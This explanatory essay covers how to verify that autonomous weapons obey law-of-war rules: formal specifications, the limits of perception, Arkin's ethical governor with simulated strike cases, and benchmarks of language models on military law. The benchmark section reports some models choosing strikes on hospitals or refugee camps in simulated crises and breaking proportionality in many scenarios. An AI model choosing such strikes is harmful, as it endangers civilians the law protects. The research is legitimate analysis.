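# Verifying that lethal autonomous robots obey a moral rule

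## What does it mean to verify that an armed robot obeys a moral rule?

A lethal autonomous robot is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Lawyers and diplomats usually call it an autonomous weapon system. Such weapons range from guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship to drones that search an area for vehicles. Much of the debate about them concerns which moral and legal rules they should follow. Verification concerns what would show that a particular machine follows a rule once people have settled on it.

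Both the law of war and ordinary morality forbid attacking a person who is surrendering, and almost nobody disputes this rule. Five links connect the rule to a robot that holds its fire: the wording of the rule, its formal specification, the decision software, perception, and the effect in the world. An error at any of these links can make the robot break the rule.

### One rule, five links

A recruit who hears the wording of a rule interprets it using what he already knows. He knows that a white cloth on a rifle barrel can signal surrender and that a white shirt on a washing line does not. He can at least think about harder cases, such as when two men in a trench raise their hands while a third keeps shooting, or when a wounded woman cannot lift her arms. A machine has none of this background unless somebody supplies it. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, a position paper by philosophers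 and engineers, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) write, "Prescriptions of good behaviour suffice for people, for machines we need algorithms." They borrow an example called Cake or Death, in which an artificial agent is unsure whether the ethical thing is to kill people or to bake them a cake, a choice no person would hesitate over. If the wording covers the wrong cases, or leaves the hard ones open, a machine can follow it exactly and still do wrong.

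Someone then has to turn the sentence into a specification, which is a statement of required behaviour precise enough to check a system against. A first attempt might read:

*for every person x, at all times: surrendering(x) → not attack(x)*

The arrow means "if the left side is true, so is the right". The formula follows the wording of the rule, but the difficulty remains of defining "surrendering" in terms a machine can compute. If the engineers choose "both hands above the shoulders for two seconds", anyone can check a robot against that definition, but it leaves out the wounded woman. Charisi and colleagues expect that designers can implement the terms of any general guideline only in a reduced form, restricted to one interpretation, preferably a clear one.

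The decision software applies the specification to a list of facts about the scene and a proposed shot, then permits or blocks the shot. Failures here resemble ordinary programming faults. A rule on self-defence may override the rule on surrender, or the program may read the facts, approve the shot, and fire a second later without rereading them. Engineers can probably show more at this link than at any other, because they can settle the rules before deployment and then use model checking to search every path through the program for a violation. The result still depends on the software's inputs. In one design that Charisi and colleagues describe, the software holds a ranking of principles such as "do no harm" and picks the action that violates them least, but it relies on outside components to identify which actions violate which principles. If those components mislabel an action, the software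 can choose wrongly even when its reasoning is correct.

The facts come from perception. A camera produces numbers for brightness and colour, and some component has to convert them into a true-or-false statement such as "this person is surrendering". Smoke, dusk, distance or an unfamiliar uniform can cause errors in this conversion, and so can enemy deception. Soldiers who learn that raised hands stop the robot have a reason to raise them and keep fighting. If a designer makes the recogniser stricter to exclude fake surrenders, it will miss more real ones.

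Suppose engineers have proved that the software never fires when it detects a surrender, but its perception system misses one surrender in fifty. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't protect the people whose surrenders are missed. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) identifies the verification of vision-based perception as a particular focus for the coming years, and says the work will probably need formal methods, simulation and testing together.

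A robot can work correctly up to the command to fire and still kill a person who has surrendered. He might raise his hands after the missile has launched, a fragment from a strike on a truck might hit him, or jamming might block the signal to recall the drone. A specification about the command to fire doesn't cover these cases. Engineers could cover them by specifying who must not be hurt, but they would then have to model blast, flight times and people's movements as well as code.

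ICRC (2026), a working paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, recommends a ban on autonomous weapons that target humans directly. This would avoid part of the problem, because a weapon that complied with the ban would not need to recognise a surrendering soldier on foot, though one that targets tanks would still have to detect a crew surrendering with a white flag in the hatch.

### Which weapons count

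In September 2026 a UN expert group, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), adopted by consensus a description of these weapons. Aurel Sari sets it out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*. Such a system combines one or more weapons with technological components, is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life as the result, and does so "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

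The word "capable" is central to this characterisation. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, the Group's chair told delegates that the test is what a system can do, not the purpose behind its design or its primary function. He added that a weapon still meets the characterisation when its users have specified a category of targets, if the machine then chooses within that category. So an officer who orders a drone to attack "armoured vehicles" in a valley, and leaves it to find them, is using an autonomous weapon.

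Sari notes that in a network of sensors, computers and launchers, the nodes that spot a target, confirm it and fire may all change with the circumstances. Engineers therefore cannot always know in advance which combination of nodes will make up the weapon, which makes it very hard to test.

*Meaningful Human Command* (2026), which appeared a few months before the Group finished, found no universally agreed definition of an autonomous weapon. It reported that the most cited one comes from a US Department of Defense directive and covers systems that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It also reported that autonomy is generally seen as a matter of degree. The September wording has not settled the definition. The chair called it a "working characterization", and Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the wording was descriptive and left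 later understandings open.

The competing definitions agree that the machine picks the target after activation, and that is a sufficient working definition. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit* (2026) describes the usual mechanism, in which sensors detect heat, movement, shape or speed and the system compares the readings with a stored target profile. The Turkish news outlet Anews points out that none of this requires artificial intelligence, though AI can make the behaviour harder to predict or explain.

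### The duties, and who owes them

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, imposes three duties in every attack. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists them for defence organisations that use AI.

Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. A barracks is a lawful target and a school is not, though a school can become one if soldiers fire from it.

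Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, when the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The rule concerns what the attacker could expect beforehand, so counting the dead afterwards is not enough to determine whether the attack complied.

Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to check the target and reduce civilian harm, such as waiting until a market has closed or calling off a strike when the supposed troop carrier turns out to be a bus.

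The surrender rule protects people who were lawful targets until they surrendered, so a robot could break it even if it distinguished soldiers from civilians perfectly.

Strictly speaking, a robot cannot obey or break any of these rules. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft that preceded the September report, places the obligations "on States, parties to armed conflict and individuals, not on machines". Saying that a robot obeys a rule is shorthand for saying that it behaves in a way that keeps the people who use it within the rule. Those people need grounds for expecting that it will. Charisi and colleagues similarly argue that in machine ethics generally, the motive for good behaviour lies with the designers, users and regulators, who all need assurance that the machine behaves as they intend.

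### Three meanings of "verify"

In engineering, verification means showing that a system meets its specification. Validation means showing that the specification, and the system built to it, do what people need in the real world. A system can pass verification but fail validation. For example, if a robot's specification is to spare anyone who holds both hands above the shoulders for two seconds, the robot can meet it and still shoot a wounded woman who is unable to raise her arms.

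Lawyers use "verify" differently, to mean checking before a particular attack that the target is military. Arms-control specialists use it to mean looking for evidence that a government is keeping a treaty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which builds on a framework of the International Atomic Energy Agency, divides that task into subgoals and requires that compliance follow by deduction if inspectors complete every subgoal perfectly. Robot engineers could apply the same condition to the five links, since successful checks on only four of them would not show that the robot obeys the rule.

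Checking whether a robot obeys its rule is verification in the engineer's sense. It bears on the lawyer's sense because an autonomous weapon moves part of the target check from the officer to the machine. According to Anews, the person operating the weapon may not know precisely what it will strike, or when or where. An operator who doesn't know this cannot look at the target and decide, and has to rely on evidence, gathered earlier by other people, that the machine tells targets apart well enough in similar conditions.

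A strike in Ukraine suggests how much the two senses of "verify" can differ. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia. Outlook India, drawing on an investigation by *The New York Times*, reports that operators directed the drone towards the station and that onboard software appeared to select the exact target, probably propane tanks. If that reconstruction is right, an engineer checking the drone against its specification might find no fault, because the software may have correctly detected the kind of object it was designed to find. Testing the image recognition could not establish whether the gas station was a military objective.

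### Agreement on the rule is not enough

Even if every government, general and philosopher agreed on the right rule, nobody could tell from that agreement whether a given machine follows it. Charisi and colleagues focus on this problem. They set aside the choice of an ethical theory and ask how, once society knows what the right thing is, anyone can make sure that the machine does it. The rule against attacking people who are surrendering illustrates the problem better than the dilemmas philosophers usually use, because there is hardly any moral dispute about it.

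Diplomats have found it easier to agree on the rules than on the evidence of compliance. The expert group's report affirms that humanitarian law applies to these weapons. To verify compliance, an engineer would have to demonstrate predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, but according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version of the report omits its earlier references to these properties.

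A sceptic can fairly answer that this problem is not new. Aircraft and missiles also carry software that can kill people if it fails, and engineers approve autopilots without a complete model of the conditions they will fly in. They write requirements, analyse the code, test the parts and then the whole system, state the conditions under which the results hold, and accept a small remaining risk. Since the 1970s, ships have carried radar-guided guns that engage incoming missiles automatically. Engineers of autonomous machines can also build on existing standards, such as ISO 26262 for vehicles and IEEE 7009 for fail-safe design, both of which *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* cites.

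Even translating law into formal logic has a civilian precedent. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of methods for automated driving, describes work that uses model checking to confirm that a car's decisions follow formalised traffic rules. Armies train and supervise human soldiers to respect a white flag and punish those who do not, but they have never proved that a soldier will respect one.

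The sceptic is right that certainty is too much to demand, since no weapon or soldier has ever provided it, and that engineers would have to use the methods listed. But the precedents are easier cases. A gun that defends a ship can rely on speed and heading, which radar measures directly, whereas surrender is an intention that has to be inferred from posture and context. The driving survey itself treats simulation and real-world testing as essential alongside formal checks, and other drivers don't usually disguise themselves to make the car break the law. Missile designers have long dealt with decoys, but a decoy that works usually wastes a missile, while a robot that fails to recognise a surrender kills someone the law protects.

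Some states go further than the sceptic and expect these weapons to bring a benefit. Russia's delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that existing law fully covers the weapons and that they offer big advantages in reducing harm. Some machines may turn out to reduce harm in some settings. But that is a claim about how they behave, so its supporters would have to establish it for a particular machine, on real sensor data, against an enemy who is trying to fool it, just as they would a claim that a robot spares people who surrender.

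## Can the laws of war be written as conditions a machine can check?

A specification has to give a yes or a no for every situation the robot might meet. Most of the modern rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty written for human officers, and only parts of it come close to meeting that requirement.

### An easy rule and a hard one

Logicians write duties in deontic logic, which adds two operators to ordinary logic: O(p), meaning that p must happen, and F(p), meaning that p must not happen. These operators let software keep reasoning after a robot breaks a rule. If a program contains the statement "the robot never fires outside the zone" and then records a shot outside it, the two statements contradict each other, and in ordinary logic, any statement follows from a contradiction. "The robot must not fire outside the zone" stays true after a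 violation, so the software can still work out what the robot should do next, such as cease fire and alert its operator.

An easy rule, for a mapped zone Z, looks like this:

*for every aim point a: not inside(a, Z) → F(attack(a))*

"Inside the zone" is a predicate, a statement that is true or false of a particular thing, and a computer can evaluate it from map coordinates. If a shot can land up to 30 metres from its aim point, engineers can shrink the zone by 30 metres on every side. Jamming may give the robot a false position, but nobody disputes what "inside" means, and investigators can establish afterwards whether a shot complied.

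The rule on surrender comes from Article 41, which protects anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. Its structure also goes into logic without much trouble:

*protected(x) = (captured(x) or expresses_surrender(x) or incapacitated(x)) and not hostile_act(x) and not escaping(x)*

*for every person x: protected(x) → F(attack(x))*

The difficulty is inside the predicates.

| Predicate | What a sensor can measure | What somebody still has to judge |
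|---|---|---|
| inside(a, Z) | Coordinates, with a known error | Nothing, once a commander has drawn the zone |
| captured(x) | Distance to the attacker's own troops | Whether those troops control him |
| expresses_surrender(x) | Raised hands, a white cloth, a dropped rifle | Whether he means to give up and has made it clear |
| incapacitated(x) | A body lying still | Whether he is too badly hurt to defend himself or is taking cover |
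| hostile_act(x) | A hand moving to a rifle | Whether he will fire it or throw it away |
| escaping(x) | Speed and direction | Whether he is evading capture or running from shellfire |

Article 41 also covers a person who "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as out of the fight, even if the attacker failed to notice. A specification that requires the robot to hold fire whenever its software detects a surrender leaves out surrenders the software should have detected but missed. To include them, engineers would need a standard for what a competent observer would have seen, and they would have to judge the detector against it.

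### Distinction: features and purposes

A machine can partly check the duty of distinction, in Articles 51 and 52, by recognizing physical features. A tank has a characteristic shape and heat pattern, and armies issue uniforms partly so that soldiers can tell each other apart.

Under Article 51(3), civilians lose their protection for as long as they "take a direct part in hostilities". A farmer loses it while he buries a bomb in a road but keeps it while he buries a water pipe, even if he makes the same movements with the same spade. Guidance published in 2009 by the International Committee of the Red Cross sets three tests for direct participation: the act must be likely to cause enough harm, cause it directly, and be meant to support one side against the other. A programmer can write a condition that requires all three, but each test is still a judgement, and the third depends on the farmer's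 purpose.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) explains that Article 52(2) makes an object a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. A bridge can meet both conditions while an armoured brigade needs it and fail them a day later, so a stored list of military objectives goes out of date. The law has no "dual-use" category, though officers often use the term for power stations and ports, so each of these is either a military objective or a civilian object at the moment of attack.

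Under the Protocol, a person also counts as a civilian in case of doubt. Software needs a numerical threshold for doubt, but the treaty doesn't give one, so the designer has to choose it, for example by letting the robot fire when it is 95 per cent confident that the person is not a civilian.

### Proportionality: no common scale

The obvious formula for the ban on excessive civilian harm, in Article 51(5)(b), is:

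*H > k × A → F(attack)*

Here H is the expected harm, A the anticipated advantage and k the point at which harm becomes excessive. To compute H, someone has to put deaths, injuries and ruined buildings on one scale. A has no unit, and the Protocol gives no value for k. Suppose a strike on an ammunition depot will probably kill four civilians. Whether four is excessive may depend on whether the depot supplies tomorrow's offensive or a garrison that is about to withdraw.

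US military planners estimate how many civilians a strike will kill, a figure that US doctrine calls the "non-combatant casualty value". Drinkall, drawing on work by the legal scholar Gregory McNeal, gives cut-offs of 30 for the 2003 invasion of Iraq and, reportedly, 35 for urban strikes in Afghanistan in 2008. Above the cut-off, a strike needed approval from as high as the Secretary of Defense or the President. A computer can check "expected deaths below 30" once it has an estimate, but the cut-off determined who had to approve a strike, not whether it was lawful. An attack expected to kill 29 civilians in order to kill one sentry would pass the check but violate Article 51, while one expected to kill 31 might be lawful if it stopped a missile battery about to fire on a city.

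Drinkall's harm score shows how a substitute can miss the case it should cover. He gives each type of civilian or dual-use target a fixed casualty figure averaged from three historical strikes, such as 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital. Military targets get no figure. A strike on a weapons factory beside a school would therefore add nothing to the score, although a military target with civilians nearby is the standard case for proportionality. He presents the scores only as a way to compare models, but a limit based on them would be precise and still fail to count civilians harmed in strikes on military targets.

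*The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026), an article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, traces such counting to the Vietnam War and warns that relying too much on computational models could displace the contextual judgement that lawful proportionality decisions need. The warning seems right for cut-offs like these, because a casualty estimate covers only one side of the proportionality comparison, and people can easily mistake it for the whole comparison.

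### Precautions: feasible for whom?

Article 57 places the duty to take "all feasible precautions" on those who plan or decide on an attack. One part of it looks like this:

*if some option b is feasible, gains a similar advantage and has harm(b) < harm(a) → F(attack(a))*

This is easier to check than proportionality, because it mostly compares civilian harm with civilian harm. But the result depends on which options are listed, and a shorter list makes the rule easier to satisfy. A drone with one warhead and ten minutes of fuel may be able to hit a truck now, hit it at the next crossroads or let it go. Its commander could also wait for dark, send a patrol or use a smaller missile. Engineers might prove that the drone always picks the least harmful of its three options, but this would not show that the commander took feasible precautions.

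A formula that takes the time available for checking targets as given would also excuse an attacker who had chosen the pace himself. *Testing the Limits* (2026), a post on the international-law blog Opinio Juris, reports that the United States credits AI tools that support targeting decisions with generating roughly 1,000 targets a day in Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. A staff of analysts that can spend an hour checking each target at ten a day could not do so at a thousand.

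### What logic-based machine ethics offers

In 2006 Selmer Bringsjord, Konstantine Arkoudas and Paul Bello proposed that engineers write a robot's ethical code in deontic logic and let the robot act only when it can prove that the action is permissible. Dennis and Slavkovik report in their 2018 survey, *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, that Bringsjord's group went on to develop the deontic cognitive event calculus, a logic for stating obligations, permissions and prohibitions explicitly. The group uses automated theorem proving to deduce what a robot should do.

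Bringsjord's group gives the example of a robot guarding a prisoner of war who attacks it. The robot must choose whether to respond with violence, but its software modules for self-defence and for handling detainees give conflicting instructions. The group argues that an add-on to one module would come too late to prevent such conflicts, so ethical reasoning has to be built into the robot's underlying architecture, at the level of the operating system, where it can predict and prevent them.

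The advantage is that each conclusion follows from the stated rules by a valid proof. Dennis and Slavkovik contrast this with Ronald Arkin's ethical governor for armed robots, which lacks a formal logical foundation. They also require that the concepts people supply correctly capture the values of the community the system serves, and for the law of war, meeting that condition is nearly all of the difficulty.

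Even explicit, readable rules can have consequences their writers didn't expect. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe software that was supposed to evacuate a smart home in a fire. They had programmed the software with the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad results. It permits such an action only if, among other conditions, the good outweighs the bad and nothing bad is the means to something good.

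In a simplified version of the model, safe people are worth +10, and having the lights on counts as −1 because it uses electricity. It is dark, so people can find the way out only with the lights on. Lighting the house and evacuating it scores +9, which meets the first condition. But the second condition forbids this plan because the lights are the means of escape and have a negative value. Valid reasoning therefore leads the home to leave its occupants in the fire.

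The developers could not agree on how to fix this. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a separate result of having the lights on, so that it is no longer a step between the lights and safety. That would change the outcome even though the facts about the house stay the same.

They use the case to argue against the view that a system is correct by construction once the people affected have read and approved its rules, since many readers would have missed the flaw. They recommend two kinds of check. One establishes that the software applies its ethical theory as written, for example by always choosing the least bad option. The other tests the rules in specific scenarios where people already know the right answer. Dennis and colleagues confirmed that an uncrewed aircraft making an emergency landing would choose a public road only when no empty field was available.

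Military lawyers could build such scenarios for surrender, involving a wounded soldier, a tank crew, or a group in which one man keeps firing. These would expose some bad definitions before deployment, but not mistakes in cases that nobody thought to include.

### Can narrow limits avoid the hard predicates?

Critics of autonomous weapons had pointed to these gaps by 2012. The roboticist Noel Sharkey argued that the law has no definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into code, since Protocol I defines civilians mainly as people who are not combatants. The philosopher Peter Asaro argued that the law requires decisions to kill to involve human judgement, which no automatic process can replace. In its report *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch doubted that a robot could read a person's intentions or weigh proportionality as a reasonable commander would.

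Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, replied in 2013 that the critics had confused a weapon with its use. Some battlefields, such as stretches of desert or open sea, have no civilians, and a weapon that could not recognise a civilian might lawfully operate there. Humans could also decide in advance how much civilian harm to accept for a given type of target.

Schmitt's reply works for some weapons. A system that attacks only submarines inside a patrolled area doesn't need to check whether a civilian is directly participating in hostilities. But his method requires an officer to make the hard judgement before launch, and that judgement is valid only for a limited time. A valley that was empty at dawn may have shepherds in it by nine. Deciding on acceptable harm in advance has the same weakness, because the military advantage can disappear while the weapon is in the air. Even under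 narrow limits, the rule against attacking people who surrender still applies to vehicle crews.

ICRC's *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026) again calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that pose an unacceptable risk of breaking the law, including unpredictable ones, and for strict regulation of the rest, which fits this mixed picture. It also objects that a machine that kills without a human decision reduces a person to a thing to be processed, and writing better conditions for the machine to check would not answer that objection.

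### Could a language model supply the judgement?

A large language model can classify an attack as excessive or not from a written description, without being given a definition of "excessive". This makes such models an obvious candidate for checking conditions that are hard to define. Researchers have tested them on the law of war since 2025, mostly as advisers to human staff, and the scores depend heavily on the questions asked.

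Flagrant violations are the easiest case. *From Rogue to Safe AI* (Mavi, Găitan and Coronado, 2025) tested eight models on 322 plainly unlawful requests based on 161 rules of customary law, such as how to disguise fighters as civilians. The models refused between 88.8 and 100 per cent of them. However, the requests are so obviously illegal that a refusal may involve no legal reasoning. One model refused 99 per cent of them but gave an explanation for fewer than 8 per cent.

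Drinkall instead had models make choices in 90 simulated crises. In each, one model ran six imaginary nations, which chose up to three actions a turn for 14 turns from a menu that included strikes on a hospital and a refugee camp. Gemini-2.5 struck at least one civilian target in 16.7 per cent of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third and LLaMA-3.1 in 66.7 per cent. Each run allowed up to 252 actions, so even LLaMA's average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets was a small share of its choices. However, the models picked these targets from a list that described what they were.

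*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing hard legal judgement. The researchers built 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945, added legal dilemmas such as human shields, and asked nine models for a course of action. Legal compliance ranged from 31 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B to 92 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38 per cent of the total. Models that overlooked a legal constraint also tended to break it, which suggests that the main problem was failing to recognise that a rule applied. Compliance rose by an average of 3.8 percentage points when the five models with a reasoning mode used it.

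The results for the three small models matter most for a weapon, because models of that size might run on board. They complied in 31 to 38.5 per cent of cases. Compressing them to save memory reduced that to between 7.5 and 14.5 per cent, and a decision still took at least 17 seconds on a gaming laptop. Li and colleagues ran the tests in January and February 2026, and newer models may do better.

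To score the nine language models under test, three experts in military law turned proportionality into a checklist, and three of those models applied it as judges. In a trial on 27 cases, five models matched the human experts 88.9 per cent of the time with the checklist and 71.1 per cent when they used their own legal judgement. The checklist made the judging more reliable by replacing the open question in Article 51 with narrower ones, but the trial could not show that this replacement was right for cases the experts had not foreseen.

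Two other benchmarks give similar but less detailed results. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns et al., 2026) tested 21 commercial models on 519 prompts based on military doctrine and found "critical gaps". *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning about human rights law, a related field, and reported overall accuracy between 0.339 and 0.577.

All of these tests used text, so the models never had to work out from an image who was in the scene. A model that scored 92 per cent would give engineers a measured rate of agreement with experts on a particular set of cases, but no definition of "excessive" to verify a weapon against.

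### Verified, and still the wrong rule

Engineers can specify limits on place, time, number of shots and type of target, and list sites the robot must never hit. They cannot directly specify surrender, direct participation in hostilities, excessive harm or feasible precautions. They have to write a substitute for each of these, and proving that the robot obeys the substitutes shows that it obeys the law only if they forbid everything the law forbids.

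Some substitutes meet that condition because they are much stricter than the law. "Never attack a person on foot", which a ban on targeting humans would include, meets it for soldiers who surrender on foot. "Never attack if any civilian harm is expected" meets it for proportionality, because an attack expected to harm no civilians cannot be disproportionate. Both rules would forbid many lawful attacks, so armed forces may reject them. A cap of 30 deaths or a two-second pose with raised hands keeps more of the weapon's military value but permits some attacks that the law forbids, and even a flawless proof of compliance would not prevent those attacks.

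The duty to take precautions may have no strict substitute of this kind except never attacking, because it also covers choices the machine doesn't control. In every case, showing that the substitute is strict enough requires a legal argument about situations in the world, which engineers can't get by checking the code.

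## How does an "ethical governor" decide whether a robot may fire?

An ethical governor is a software component that checks each use of force a robot proposes against stored rules and blocks whatever the rules forbid. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed the best-known design with US Army funding. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes a prototype run on a simulated drone. The paper includes the algorithm, a table of acceptable harm and two test cases, so anyone can work out by hand what the governor would decide given a set of facts.

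The name comes from the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the machine within safe limits. Arkin's version sits between the program that controls the robot and the hardware that fires its weapons. When the control program proposes an action, the governor either passes it on or replaces it with a non-lethal one. In the prototype, the non-lethal action is for the drone to continue its mission. The governor doesn't search for targets or plan missions.

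### From a proposed shot to a decision

Suppose the control program proposes to bomb a line of vehicles. A module called the evidence generator takes in sensor data, mission information such as the boundaries of the area, and any outside intelligence. It turns these into true-or-false statements, called assertions, such as "target is in the kill zone" or "target is near a medical facility". It posts them on a "blackboard", a shared memory that the rest of the governor reads, and rebuilds the list every time the control program proposes an action.

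The design also relies on the robot's perception system to attach a certainty figure to each thing it classifies. Someone sets a threshold before the mission, and the governor evaluates an attack only if the target is "sufficiently discriminated", meaning that the robot has identified it as an enemy with at least that much certainty. The threshold therefore sets how much doubt is acceptable, which Protocol I does not quantify.

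Next, the governor loads its rules. Each has a type (prohibition or obligation), a source, a description in plain language for the operator, a switch that turns it on or off, and a logical form. Prohibitions from the law of war sit in long-term memory, and changing them takes a special two-key permission. Rules of engagement, the orders on the use of force for a particular mission, sit in short-term memory. The rule that protects cultural sites has this logical form:

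*target_discriminated and target_near_cultural_landmark*

If both parts are true, the prohibition is true, and a single true prohibition blocks the attack. The governor tests all the prohibitions first. If none is true, at least one obligation, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged", must be true before the robot may fire. Otherwise the robot holds its fire, even against a lawful target.

With prohibitions F₁ to Fₙ and obligations O₁ to Oₘ, the whole test is:

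*may_fire = discriminated and not (F₁ or … or Fₙ) and (O₁ or … or Oₘ) and harm_acceptable*

Under this structure, an extra prohibition can only make the robot fire less often, and no obligation can override a prohibition. For example, a rule on self-defence could not cancel the rule on surrender unless a programmer had written that exception into the prohibition.

The governor's logic is deliberately simple. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, a later account of the same work, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012) argue that the governor doesn't need deontic logic because the law of war and the rules of engagement are fairly clear about what they require and forbid. That is true of conditions such as "near a hospital", but much less true of surrender or direct participation in hostilities.

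### How the prototype weighs civilian harm

An attack that passes both sets of rules must also pass a harm estimate. The simulated drone could carry a chain gun, Hellfire missiles and two types of 500-pound bomb, and the team invented statistics for each weapon. Against a convoy of two to four vehicles, a Hellfire has a 20 per cent chance of success and can harm civilians within 20 feet. The GBU-12 bomb has a 90 per cent chance and can harm civilians within 2,000 feet.

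The algorithm starts with the most effective weapon and goes through every release position from which that weapon would destroy the target. It rejects any position that would break a prohibition, for example because the blast would damage a hospital. For the rest, it estimates structural damage and casualties, which the pseudocode calls "carnage", and keeps the position with the least. If that position would cause too much harm for a target of this importance, the algorithm tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon is acceptable, the governor suppresses the attack.

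A table defines "too much". Its rows rate the military necessity of attacking the target from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
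| 5 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

Arkin and colleagues call these values "purely hypothetical", so they are not a proposal for real wars, but the form of the table shows how a governor would handle proportionality. It replaces the anticipated advantage with a whole number and the expected harm with one of four bands. A person chooses the number, as Arkin confirmed in an interview with Weng (*Technical challenges in machine ethics*, 2017). At level 5, no amount of estimated harm rules out an attack as long as every prohibition is false. The legal ban on excessive harm has no such exemption for important targets.

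In the published pseudocode, the search stops at the first weapon that passes, and the algorithm minimises harm only across release positions for that weapon. It could therefore choose a bomb that causes low civilian harm without checking whether a missile would cause none. That choice isn't necessarily unlawful, because the missile might well fail to destroy the convoy.

The 2009 text's description of the governor also differs from its algorithm. According to the description, the governor suppresses an attack when the harm search fails. In the main listing, however, the line that optimises proportionality is followed by "Engage Target", with no branch to handle failure. The version in Arkin, Ulam and Wagner adds the missing branch, which prevents engagement if proportionality cannot be achieved. The simulation software may have behaved correctly all along, but an engineer who built a governor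 from the first listing alone could have produced one that fires after finding no acceptable way to do so.

Once all the tests are complete, the result goes to the "lethality permitter", which either allows the weapons to fire or prevents them from firing. If the governor suppresses an attack, it also reports which rules blocked the attack, so that the robot or its commander can replan.

### Two simulated attacks

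The team tested the governor in MissionLab, a program for specifying and simulating robot missions. A simulated drone with four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs flew a set route on a "hunter-killer" mission. It was allowed to attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside two kill zones. For the demonstration, the control program proposed attacking every enemy it identified, so any restraint had to come from the governor. The team rated military necessity at 2.

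In the first published case, the drone finds a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone. The evidence generator posts four relevant assertions: the drone has identified the target, the target is in the kill zone, it is a group of soldiers, and it is near a cultural landmark. The prohibition on attacks near cultural landmarks applies, so the governor suppresses the attack.

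Most people would want that result, but the rule that produces it concerns the site. None of the prohibitions listed for the demonstration refers to mourners. If the same funeral had taken place in an open field, any civilians present would have depended on the harm estimate for protection.

In the second case, the drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital close by to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. At first, the obligation to engage convoys applies and no prohibition does. The search for somewhere to drop a GBU-12 then rejects positions where the blast would damage the hospital or the apartment building and finds one that spares both. No position is free of danger to civilians, and the chosen one may kill anyone in the taxi. Necessity 2 permits low collateral damage, so the governor lets the drone bomb the convoy.

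If the person rating the target had entered 1 instead of 2, the table would have ruled out that bomb drop. A prohibition protects the hospital at every level of necessity, but only the harm table protects the apartment building, and it would stop doing so at level 5.

Neither published case includes a surrender, but the algorithm provides for one. If an identified target surrenders or is wounded, the governor reclassifies him as a non-combatant and notifies friendly forces to take him prisoner. In the listing, however, this step comes after a prohibition has blocked the attack. It would help a surrendering soldier only if surrender were among the prohibitions and the perception system had reported that he was surrendering.

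### The cemetery again, with one fact missing

In both simulations the governor received correct facts. Arkin and colleagues call it a "major assumption" of their research that a robot can tell targets apart accurately in the confusion of battle. The cemetery case shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose the assertion "target is near a cultural landmark" never reaches the blackboard, perhaps because the drone's map doesn't show the cemetery, and everything else stays the same. Suppose too that the software treats any statement absent from the blackboard as false, a common convention in programs of this kind.

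| Step | Published case | Same case, assertion missing |
|---|---|---|
| Has the drone identified the target? | Yes | Yes |
| Landmark prohibition | True and true: true | True and false: false |
| Other prohibitions | Make no difference | False |
| Obligation to attack | Not reached | True, if orders require attacks on enemy groups |
| Harm estimate | Not reached | Acceptable, if low enough for necessity 2 |
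| Result | Suppressed | Permitted |

In the second run, the drone attacks the funeral. The governor applied its rules correctly in both runs. An engineer could prove that it never permits an attack when it evaluates one of its prohibitions as true. That proof would cover both runs, because in the second the software evaluated the prohibition as false.

Later steps might still prevent the attack. If the orders contain no obligation that covers groups of soldiers, the robot holds its fire. The harm estimate could also block the attack if perception has counted civilian mourners, but if perception has classified everyone at the graveside as a soldier, the estimated civilian harm may be zero. The search retests the prohibitions for each release position, but it uses the same incomplete facts, so it repeats the error.

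Omitting a fact is dangerous when it would have triggered a prohibition that protects people. Examples are "near a hospital", "near a landmark" and "is surrendering". Other missing facts can stop the robot from firing. If "target discriminated" is missing, the first condition fails, and if "target is a convoy" is missing, the obligation to engage convoys fails.

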